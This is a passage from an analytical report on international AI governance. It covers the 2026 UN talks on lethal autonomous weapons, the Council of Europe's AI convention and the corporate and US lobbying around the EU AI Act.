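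In 2023 the parties asked the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair produced a draft, called the "rolling text", and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries agreed.

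The group adopted its elements in early September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text, which 128 countries had accepted, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. It calls on states to keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area of operation, and, where feasible, make it possible to stop them. It also calls for precautions against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too much.

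The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out that the group had agreed on no specific prohibitions. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had broad support but was dropped from the final version. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

### The review conference of November 2026

The group's mandate ended in 2026, so the review conference in Geneva had to decide what came next. Governments arrived with very different plans, which 日本時事新聞 compared with the eventual decision:

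| Plan | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft by the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 days in 2027 |
| Main treaty proposal | A new protocol | Draft by the 2028 meeting of parties | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 meeting of parties | 10 days a year |

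Russia stalled the opening of the conference on Monday 16 November. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) described the cause as a dispute over observer rights. Tariq Rauf, a former verification official at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026) that Russia objected to the European Union's right to speak. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they met informally all week and could not formally review the convention.

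Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International, who followed the drafting of the mandate, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of that proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday night its supporters made repeated concessions. The "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and then simply an instrument. At about two in the morning, the group's task was still to "negotiate", and the text still mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By half past three, the task was to "elaborate" an instrument, and the prohibitions had been removed.

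The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Some delegates suspected that Russia was citing this lack of instructions as a bargaining tactic. They had no way to check whether the constraint was real, and the tactic worked either way.

The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group must now write the instrument itself instead of a list of elements. It must also recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group makes its recommendations by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block this one too. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also a glass half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had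 wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of the year.

### What the governments say they need

In a working paper on 4 November, the United States argued that governments can revise a non-binding text as technology and tactics change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The first argument is a standard and reasonable one for soft law, but it fits poorly with the American timetable, which allowed three years for a first version of a non-binding text and five before the group reported to the next review conference.

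Russia holds that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia cited a 2024 paper in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russian diplomats have also argued that automation can make weapons more accurate and so spare civilians. Israel makes a similar argument. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists Israel, the United States and Russia among the large arms producers that opposed binding rules.

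China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not propose banning their development. It also defined them so narrowly that the ban would have covered few weapons anyone wanted to build. India has called a treaty premature and warned against stigmatising a technology that could make attacks more precise. India also borders China, which gives it a reason to avoid limits that China might not accept.

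Ukraine's most immediate reason to avoid strict limits on autonomous weapons is military. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish its attack alone is much harder to stop. Deen quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that drones caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine. If Ukraine accepted strict limits while Russia refused them, it would give up a defence in the middle of a war.

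Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. These states have security arguments as well as humanitarian ones. The General Assembly resolutions they support warn of an arms race, a lower threshold for war, and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups. A state with no prospect of leading in such weapons also has good reason to want them restricted before they become cheap.

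Rivalry explains most of the resistance. CCW protocols do not provide for inspections of arms factories, so a new one would intrude less on sovereignty than the nuclear treaties did. Companies played little visible part in Geneva, where governments were defending weapons they buy themselves. But without inspections, a protocol would give a state little assurance that its rivals were complying, because a software change that outsiders would not see can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous.

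### Definitions and "meaningful human control"

For years delegates disagreed about how to define an autonomous weapon. China's 2018 definition required, among other things, that the weapon be impossible to stop once started and able to learn to exceed human expectations. Others wanted to include any weapon that chooses its own targets. The definition would determine which countries' existing weapons a treaty covered. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at enemy radars it finds for itself.

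The elements of September 2026 give a workable description of a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. They exclude cases in which a person chooses the specific target and the time of the attack. If a pilot picks out a particular tank and orders a strike on it, a drone that steers itself for the last kilometre because of jamming would seem to fall outside this description. The description would cover a drone sent to search a valley for an hour and attack any tank it found.

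"Meaningful human control" causes a similar problem. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, and the ICRC and many governments have adopted it. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of its own military policy. "Control" could mean that a person must approve every strike. That would rule out many defences against incoming missiles, because their operators have only seconds to react. It could also mean that a commander sets the area, time limit and type of target beforehand, which many autonomous weapons could satisfy. The phrase attracted wide support partly because governments could read it either way.

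Asking for clarity is therefore legitimate, since soldiers cannot obey a rule that nobody can interpret. It also suits a government that wants to delay, because there is always another term to define. How a government acts once it has a definition can help distinguish the two motives. In September all the parties accepted a description of the weapons, but in November Russia and the United States still opposed negotiating a protocol, so the lack of a definition was evidently not their main objection. The seven states that led the push for a treaty argued that the group should settle the remaining questions during negotiations instead of discussing them all again first.

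### The votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can block its resolutions. The resolutions do not bind governments, but the votes show how isolated the opponents are. States vote on disarmament resolutions first in the Assembly's First Committee and then in the full Assembly.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) records the vote on the first resolution about autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* give the full Assembly's figures for the next two years.

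| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

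The American position changed the most. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, as *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) noted, and was not among the opponents in 2024. Under Donald Trump, it voted against in 2025 and 2026. Israel and North Korea moved from abstaining in 2023 to voting against. India moved in the opposite direction, and by December 2025 it neither opposed nor abstained. China abstained in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

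Support among the other states barely changed. The First Committee voted 161 to 3 in 2024, with 13 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024), and 156 to 5 in 2025, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In each of the four years, between 91 and 93 percent of the states that voted or abstained were in favour.

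These majorities overstate support for a treaty, because the early resolutions called for little action. The 2024 resolution provided for two days of consultations in New York, and Stop Killer Robots complained that a few heavily armed states had weakened it even in a forum where they had no veto. The 2025 resolution called on CCW parties to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 resolution went further, urging them to proceed to negotiations, and received almost the same share of the vote. Three weeks later, two of the five governments that had voted against it helped keep the word "negotiate" out of the Geneva decision.

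### Voluntary rules

Some governments have sought voluntary commitments instead of binding law. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. The organisers had not invited Russia. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, 61 countries, including the United States, supported a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China declined.

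At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a commitment to 20 principles. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China declined. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. Trump and Xi have a separate understanding about human involvement in military action.

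The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit. Under it, governments should review new weapons for legality, test them thoroughly, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China, Russia and India had not.

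The United States defends voluntary rules by arguing that governments can adopt them quickly and widely. The REAIM summits weaken this argument. Fewer states signed as the texts became more specific, and the United States itself refused to sign one even though it had no legal force. Slow ratification is therefore unlikely to be its main objection to a treaty.

### Leaving the consensus forum

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate somewhere else. They have done this twice with weapons that the CCW failed to ban.

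In May 1996, CCW parties agreed on stricter rules for landmines but no ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a treaty prohibiting anti-personnel mines. Only states that already favoured a ban took full part in the talks, and the rules for the final negotiations in Oslo allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, among other changes. The other states refused, and the United States, which could have blocked the treaty in the CCW, withdrew. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa treaty.

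Norway repeated the method with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after a CCW review conference declined to negotiate a ban in 2006. The "Oslo Process" took less than two years, and 107 states adopted a convention banning them in Dublin in May 2008. They settled the disputed definition of a cluster munition during the negotiations, exempting weapons with only a few submunitions that each detect a single target and can disable themselves. In 2011 the United States supported a weaker CCW protocol that would have allowed many newer cluster munitions. About fifty states feared it would undermine the ban, and this time they used the consensus rule to block a proposal that military powers supported.

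A majority in the General Assembly can also start treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Stop Killer Robots has called for a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". Rauf told Deen that a new Oslo Process would depend on what the CCW achieves by 2028, and on whether the states that want a treaty are willing to leave if it fails. The two-year mandate gives more cautious states a reason to wait.

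### Would a treaty without the military powers matter?

The obvious objection to leaving the UN talks and negotiating a treaty elsewhere is that the treaty would bind only states that would have behaved well anyway. Japan made a version of this argument in 2024, when it told the UN that it preferred "effective rules" that included the countries with advanced technology over legally binding provisions. 日本時事新聞 adds that a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan but not its neighbours. The nuclear ban treaty lends the objection some support, since none of its 74 parties in October 2025 had nuclear weapons.

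Members of the landmine treaty destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, so many of them gave something up. The treaty also seems to have influenced states outside it. The United States never joined, but it almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions ended production in 2016, after years of pressure on companies that made them. Such influence helps explain why the United States and Russia try to prevent negotiations on autonomous weapons rather than simply declining to join a treaty.

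That influence has weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, began leaving the landmine treaty, and Lithuania also left the cluster munition convention. These states had been willing to comply until they felt threatened by Russia, which had joined neither treaty.

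A ban on autonomous weapons would probably face more of this pressure. Mines were an old technology that many generals thought they could replace, while the value of autonomy is growing. Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatize. Investigators can identify a mine from its fragments, but they may not be able to tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person or a program chose the target. A treaty among willing states could still slow exports and stop its members from buying the most indiscriminate weapons, but it would do much less to restrain the armies of the United States, Russia and China.

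## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only completed treaty on AI that governments meant to be legally binding. It covers AI's effects on people's rights, for instance when a welfare office uses software to decide who gets a benefit, but not the military uses that delegates discussed in Geneva. To win the signatures of the United States and other countries with large technology industries, its supporters gave up a uniform rule for private companies. The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, but by late October 2026 too few governments had ratified it for it to take effect.

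### Who negotiated the treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. It is separate from the European Union, although every EU country belongs to it. The Council began work on an AI treaty in 2019, and its Committee on Artificial Intelligence started drafting in 2022. The European Commission negotiated for the EU. Eleven states from outside the Council also took part, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Mexico and Australia. China did not take part, and the Council had expelled Russia in March 2022 for invading Ukraine. Most of the governments taking part were therefore friendly to one another, which made the talks much easier than those at the UN.

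The American, Canadian and Japanese delegates could not vote. But as CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* pointed out, the treaty would have less reach without their countries' signatures, so a threat not to sign gave them considerable influence.

The Council of Europe admitted 68 representatives of civil society and industry as observers, but a drafting group that excluded civil society wrote the text. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the US government proposed the exclusion. Before the last session, in March 2024, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group, complained in *The CoE Convention on AI* that outsiders would have less than 24 hours to read the revised draft. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) records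 that a network of national human rights institutions objected to the contents and the procedure. The negotiating committee noted the objection and approved the text, which the Council's foreign ministers adopted in May 2024.

### What parties must do

The Council of Europe treaty (2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that protect human rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law when anyone designs, uses or retires an AI system. The measures must serve general principles such as transparency, privacy, equality and accountability. Under Article 14, people whose rights an AI system violates must have a way to complain, and those affected by its decisions must be able to get enough information to contest them. Article 16 requires parties to ensure that risks are identified, documented and reduced. Article 26 requires each country to have an independent body that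 oversees compliance.

A government could meet many of these duties without passing new laws. The word "maintain" allows it to rely on existing laws, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) adds that guidance without legal force can sometimes be enough. The report also says that no provision is intended to create new human rights obligations. On Abbott and Snidal's scale, the treaty scores high on obligation and low on precision.

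The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, took part in the talks as a member of the EU delegation. In a statement before the last session, the EDPS (2024) warned that the draft's general and "largely declarative" provisions would lead countries to apply the treaty differently. It was also deeply concerned that the draft prohibited no uses of AI. The Council of Europe had set a precedent for such a ban with its protocol against human cloning. Article 16(4) of the final treaty only requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

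A December 2023 draft, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023), helps show what the negotiators gave up. Much of the stronger wording was in square brackets, which means they had never agreed on it.

| Subject | Draft of December 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Three options, one of which covered them on the same terms as public bodies | Each party chooses how to cover them |
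| National security | Four options, three of them limited to "essential" interests | Exemption for all national security interests |
| Bans | Parties create mechanisms for a moratorium or ban | Parties assess whether they need one |
| Whistleblowers | Parties protect them | No provision |
| Environment | Parties may have to preserve it | A mention in the preamble |

### The choice over private companies

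Article 3(1)(a) applies the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For other companies, Article 3(1)(b) lets each party either apply the treaty's principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks those companies create. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time. Under the explanatory report, the second option can include voluntary measures, so a government could try to meet a binding obligation with pledges from its companies.

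Global Partners Digital (2024), a civil-society group that observed the talks, called the treatment of companies the most contentious issue throughout. According to the National Law Review, the European Commission wanted the treaty to cover both the public and private sectors by default, while the United States wanted it to cover companies only if their own government opted in. The talks stalled over this in January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign.

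European countries were divided over the treaty's scope. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty* reports that Germany, France, Spain, Czechia, Estonia, Ireland and Hungary also supported a limited scope because more countries would then accept the treaty. Climate negotiators had faced the same trade-off between strict terms and wide membership.

Companies were lobbying at the same time. On 24 January, SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), which appears on the website of an American software trade association, urged the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, to oppose binding standards for private industry. It warned that handing regulatory authority to "an unelected European body" while American lawmakers were still debating their own rules would endanger the country's lead in AI. The letter used arguments about sovereignty and rivalry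 to defend companies from regulation.

The argument about US sovereignty was exaggerated, since the treaty could bind the United States only if the country ratified it. The argument about timing was stronger, because ratification could have committed the country to rules for companies before Congress had decided what it wanted. President Joe Biden's administration signed on the first day it could, once it had a way to avoid applying the treaty's duties to companies. This suggests that the main obstacle for the administration was the burden on American companies.

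The EDPS objected that a treaty limited to public bodies would contradict the Council's instructions to the committee, which had asked for an instrument covering all sectors. ARTICLE 19's *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve-outs*, an open letter from a coalition of campaign groups, called for equal coverage of the public and private sectors. The Council's parliamentary assembly, PACE, welcomed the treaty but regretted that it did not cover both sectors equally. Karine Caunes of CAIDP said the text did not fully cover the systems with the greatest impact, which companies deploy. Her criticism applies especially to frontier AI.

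### Security, defence and research

Under Article 3(2), a party does not have to apply the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests. The exemption covers companies as well as public agencies. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether.

Facial recognition shows how the exemptions work. The treaty would cover its use by police to find a burglar, because ordinary law enforcement is within the treaty's scope. An intelligence service could use the same software to follow suspected spies without applying the treaty, and an army's use of it to choose targets would be outside the treaty's scope. If a shop used it to identify customers, the treaty's effect would depend on how the country had chosen to deal with private companies.

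The December 2023 draft does not name the governments behind each security option, but EU governments had their own reasons to want an exemption. A document from the Council of the EU, where those governments meet, states that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. It requires the Commission to respect that limit when representing the EU under the treaty. The drafters took the wording of the defence exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work, so no government needed to campaign for it.

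ARTICLE 19's coalition rejected blanket exemptions for national security, arguing that they leave room for abuse. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, feared that technology companies and governments' "security hardliners" would get their way. The EDPS did not object to either exemption in its statement. Governments can answer that Article 3(2) still requires security work to respect human rights law, so an intelligence service remains subject to the European Convention on Human Rights. But the service avoids the new treaty's duties to document AI systems and give people a way to complain. Without those duties, people may never learn that an agency has violated their rights.

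A third exemption, in Article 3(3), matters more for frontier AI. It excludes research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a dangerous model largely outside the treaty, which would cover the model's design and development only after release.

### Oversight without a court

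No court can enforce the treaty. Article 23 creates a conference of the parties, in which governments discuss how the treaty is working and recommend how to interpret it. The conference has no fixed timetable, and its recommendations are not binding. Article 24 requires each party to report, within two years of joining and periodically after that, on what it has done to carry out the treaty. If two parties disagree about the treaty's meaning, Article 29 requires them to negotiate or find another peaceful solution.

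The European Court of Human Rights can still hear a complaint that a member state's use of AI violated the older human rights convention. It cannot do so for the United States, Canada or Japan, which do not belong to that convention and would probably not have accepted its judgments about their companies. *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*, a repost of a Euractiv article from June 2023, describes an American-led effort to exclude companies and also raises concerns about weaker enforcement.

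CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* is more hopeful and expects the conference's interpretations to strengthen the treaty over time. The conference could, for example, recommend a common standard for telling people they are talking to a machine. The explanatory report says parties should consider such advice in good faith. But a government that disagreed could ignore it, and any formal amendment needs every party's acceptance. A party can also leave on about three months' notice.

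### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026. In late October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed 21 signatures and only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

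An EU ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. No individual EU country has signed. Unless some do, the three must come from the fifteen Council members that have signed, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

The delay is not yet unusual. The Council's cybercrime convention, which had the same ratification threshold, opened for signature in November 2001 and took effect in July 2004. But the compromise over companies has not yet bound the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan or Britain, which had all pressed for a narrower treaty. It persuaded them to sign by February 2025, but none had ratified the treaty by October 2026.

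The United States has not withdrawn its signature, but it has taken no further step towards joining since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. It has neither ratified the treaty nor declared how it would treat private companies. The administration's rejection of "global governance" of AI at the UN in September 2025 suggests that it has little interest in joining, even with the exemption that satisfied the previous administration.

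### Is this what binding AI law looks like?

On an optimistic reading, the treaty shows that binding AI law is possible. Dozens of governments, including that of the United States, home to the most advanced AI companies, agreed on a text after about two years of drafting. The only reservation the treaty allows lets federal states respect the powers of their regions. Governments can later add stricter protocols. According to the explanatory report, parties that initially choose not to apply the treaty's duties to companies are expected to develop their approach over time.

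A more sceptical reading is that states accepted the treaty because it would change little. The EU's ratification is consistent with this. When the European Commission (2025) proposed joining, it planned to meet the treaty's duties concerning companies through the EU AI Act and other existing EU law. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's duties to companies, but it has not ratified. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The sceptical reading fits the record so far better, although no government has yet had to carry out the treaty, and the EU would probably have ratified it whichever reading is correct.

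The first reports from parties without a comprehensive AI law would be more informative. If one of them lists ten measures and eight were in force before it joined, the treaty could have caused at most two. If a similar country outside the treaty adopted the same two at about the same time, the treaty may have caused neither. New complaint procedures or company rules that appeared only in countries that had joined would support the optimistic reading.

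A change that a government did not want would be even stronger evidence. For example, a party might stop using an AI system after the conference criticised it or a domestic court relied on the treaty. A country with large AI companies might also ratify, declare that the full duties apply to those companies, and keep the declaration when they complained. If governments instead list old laws, choose the weaker option for companies and ignore the conference's advice, the treaty will mainly be evidence that they can agree to continue what they were already doing.

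## The EU AI Act, its lobbyists and its postponement

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much stricter than the Council of Europe convention and applies directly in 27 countries. Regulators can fine companies that break it, including foreign companies that offer AI in the EU, so American developers and the US government had good reason to try to change it. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for the most capable models out of the Act. In 2026, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI. The rules for the most capable models remained in the Act both times, and the EU has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

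### What the Act requires

The Act regulates most AI according to how it is used. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It classes other uses as high-risk, including ranking job applicants and keeping a medical device safe. A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible. Chatbots and deepfakes are mostly subject to disclosure rules.

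The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers must generally document how their models work and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Like the Council of Europe convention, the Act does not cover defence, national security or most research done before a system is released.

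The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments meet, must both approve them. In the Council, most laws need the support of 55 percent of the states, representing 65 percent of the population. No government has the veto that Russia and the United States used in the autonomous weapons talks, but four states with more than 35 percent of the population can block a law. France, Germany and Italy have about 47 percent, so they needed only one other state to do so.

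### The fight over foundation models

The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and in June 2023 the Parliament voted to add duties for "foundation models", as they were then called. About 150 business executives then warned in an open letter that Europe would miss its chance to catch up in technology (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, *AI regulation in the European Union*, 2024).

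Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, lobbied alongside the American companies. According to *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023), a statement from the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023 and put Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, in charge of EU relations.

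On 9 November 2023, government delegates in a technical committee of the Council opposed any rules for foundation models. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, as the law firm Taylor Wessing recounts in its commentary *AI Act at risk* (2023). France, Germany and Italy then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper, according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). A critic on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) objected that companies would only declare lofty principles, since nobody outside the companies would check or punish them.

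Corporate resistance explains the joint paper better than national rivalry does. The three governments wanted their own developers to catch up with American ones, but self-regulation would have given OpenAI and Google the same freedom as Mistral. A government worried mainly about American competitors could have asked for strict rules that applied only to the largest models, most of which were American.

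Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, after 36 hours of talks. It imposed some duties on providers of all general-purpose models and more on providers of the most capable ones. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that the deal severely weakened most of the binding obligations. That criticism is fair relative to what the Parliament wanted, but France, Germany and Italy had wanted no binding rules for these models, and the final law included duties backed by fines. Two months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. This weakened the argument that lighter rules would make Europe less dependent on American companies.

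### What companies asked for

Few companies opposed regulation altogether. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith studied responses to a public consultation the Commission held in 2020, before it drafted the Act. They kept 505 of the 1,216 responses, all from identified organisations based or represented in the EU. Companies and business associations submitted 201 of the 505. On a scale of 1 to 5, respondents rated six concerns about AI, such as discrimination, and the importance of six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight. The table gives the study's estimated averages.

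| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than every other group and wanted laxer rules, but they still rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology companies scored about the same as other businesses on this question. The gap between businesses and other groups was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, which may help explain why the governments of countries with their own AI companies led the resistance in 2023.

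Companies risked little by giving these answers, because nobody had yet written the rules. A company could rate human oversight as very important and later oppose the article that required it. In written comments, the trade association Digital Europe already asked the EU to avoid burdensome requirements for companies that serve markets around the world. The study also measured what organisations wanted, so it does not show whose wishes the EU followed.

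### What the lobbying figures measure

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, add up what technology companies and their associations declare spending on lobbying EU institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) put the total at €97 million a year in 2021 and €113 million in 2023. By October 2025 it had reached €151 million (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*), 56 percent more than in 2021.

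LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) puts technology lobbying spending at €73 million, counting only the 23 companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each. Meta declares the most of any company, at €10 million or more. The figures come from the EU's voluntary Transparency Register, where organisations report their own spending in ranges, and the league uses the bottom of each range.

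The campaigners believe that companies often declare too little. However, when they complained about suspicious entries from all industries in 2025, the corrections mostly lowered the declared amounts. Organisations added €2.5 million to their declarations and cut €23.1 million, and entries worth another €22.2 million disappeared. The 2026 league leaves out 16 entries that seemed too high. The upward trend is probably real, since well-known companies account for much of it. Amazon, for example, declared €1.75 million in 2020 and €9 million in 2026.

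Like the American climate lobbying data, the totals do not show what the money achieved. They cover lobbying on every EU digital law, including those on privacy and competition, and nobody knows how much of the spending concerned the AI Act. But lobbying is cheap compared with what is at stake. A company with worldwide sales of €150 billion could face a fine of €4.5 billion under the rules for general-purpose models, 450 times Meta's minimum declared lobbying budget.

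In 2023, 86 percent of senior European Commission officials' meetings on AI were with industry, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Officials depend on companies for technical information, but the imbalance gave campaigners and independent researchers much less chance to challenge what companies said.

### The code of practice

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Act states them in general terms, so the AI Office, a part of the Commission, arranged for independent experts to write a more detailed code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, and one that does not sign must show this in some other way.

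Large technology companies pressed the Commission to weaken the code, according to a Corporate Europe Observatory report described in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object. The final version appeared in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models decide in advance which risks they would consider unacceptable, test for them before release, and report serious incidents.

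OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The safety chapter was a fairly small step for several of the American companies, because they had already published similar policies.

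Meanwhile, European companies were campaigning to pause the Act. Dozens of start-ups published an open letter, and days later a coalition of 60 companies made a similar appeal. The coalition included the founders of Mistral, Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy, according to the news site BeBeez. Mistral signed the code in the same month that its founders asked for a delay. The two positions are compatible, because a company that would prefer fewer duties still benefits from knowing how to meet the ones it has.

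### Pressure from Washington

Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes a late push against the Act by the US government, under President Joe Biden, on behalf of technology companies. The pressure became much more public in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. At a security conference in Munich that February, Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, said the company would ask Trump for help whenever it felt that EU rules discriminated against it, according to LobbyControl.

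In August 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told American diplomats to campaign against the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Later that month Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules harmed American companies. He had just concluded a trade deal with the EU in which both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the EU did not agree to change the AI Act. In November the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to looser digital rules.

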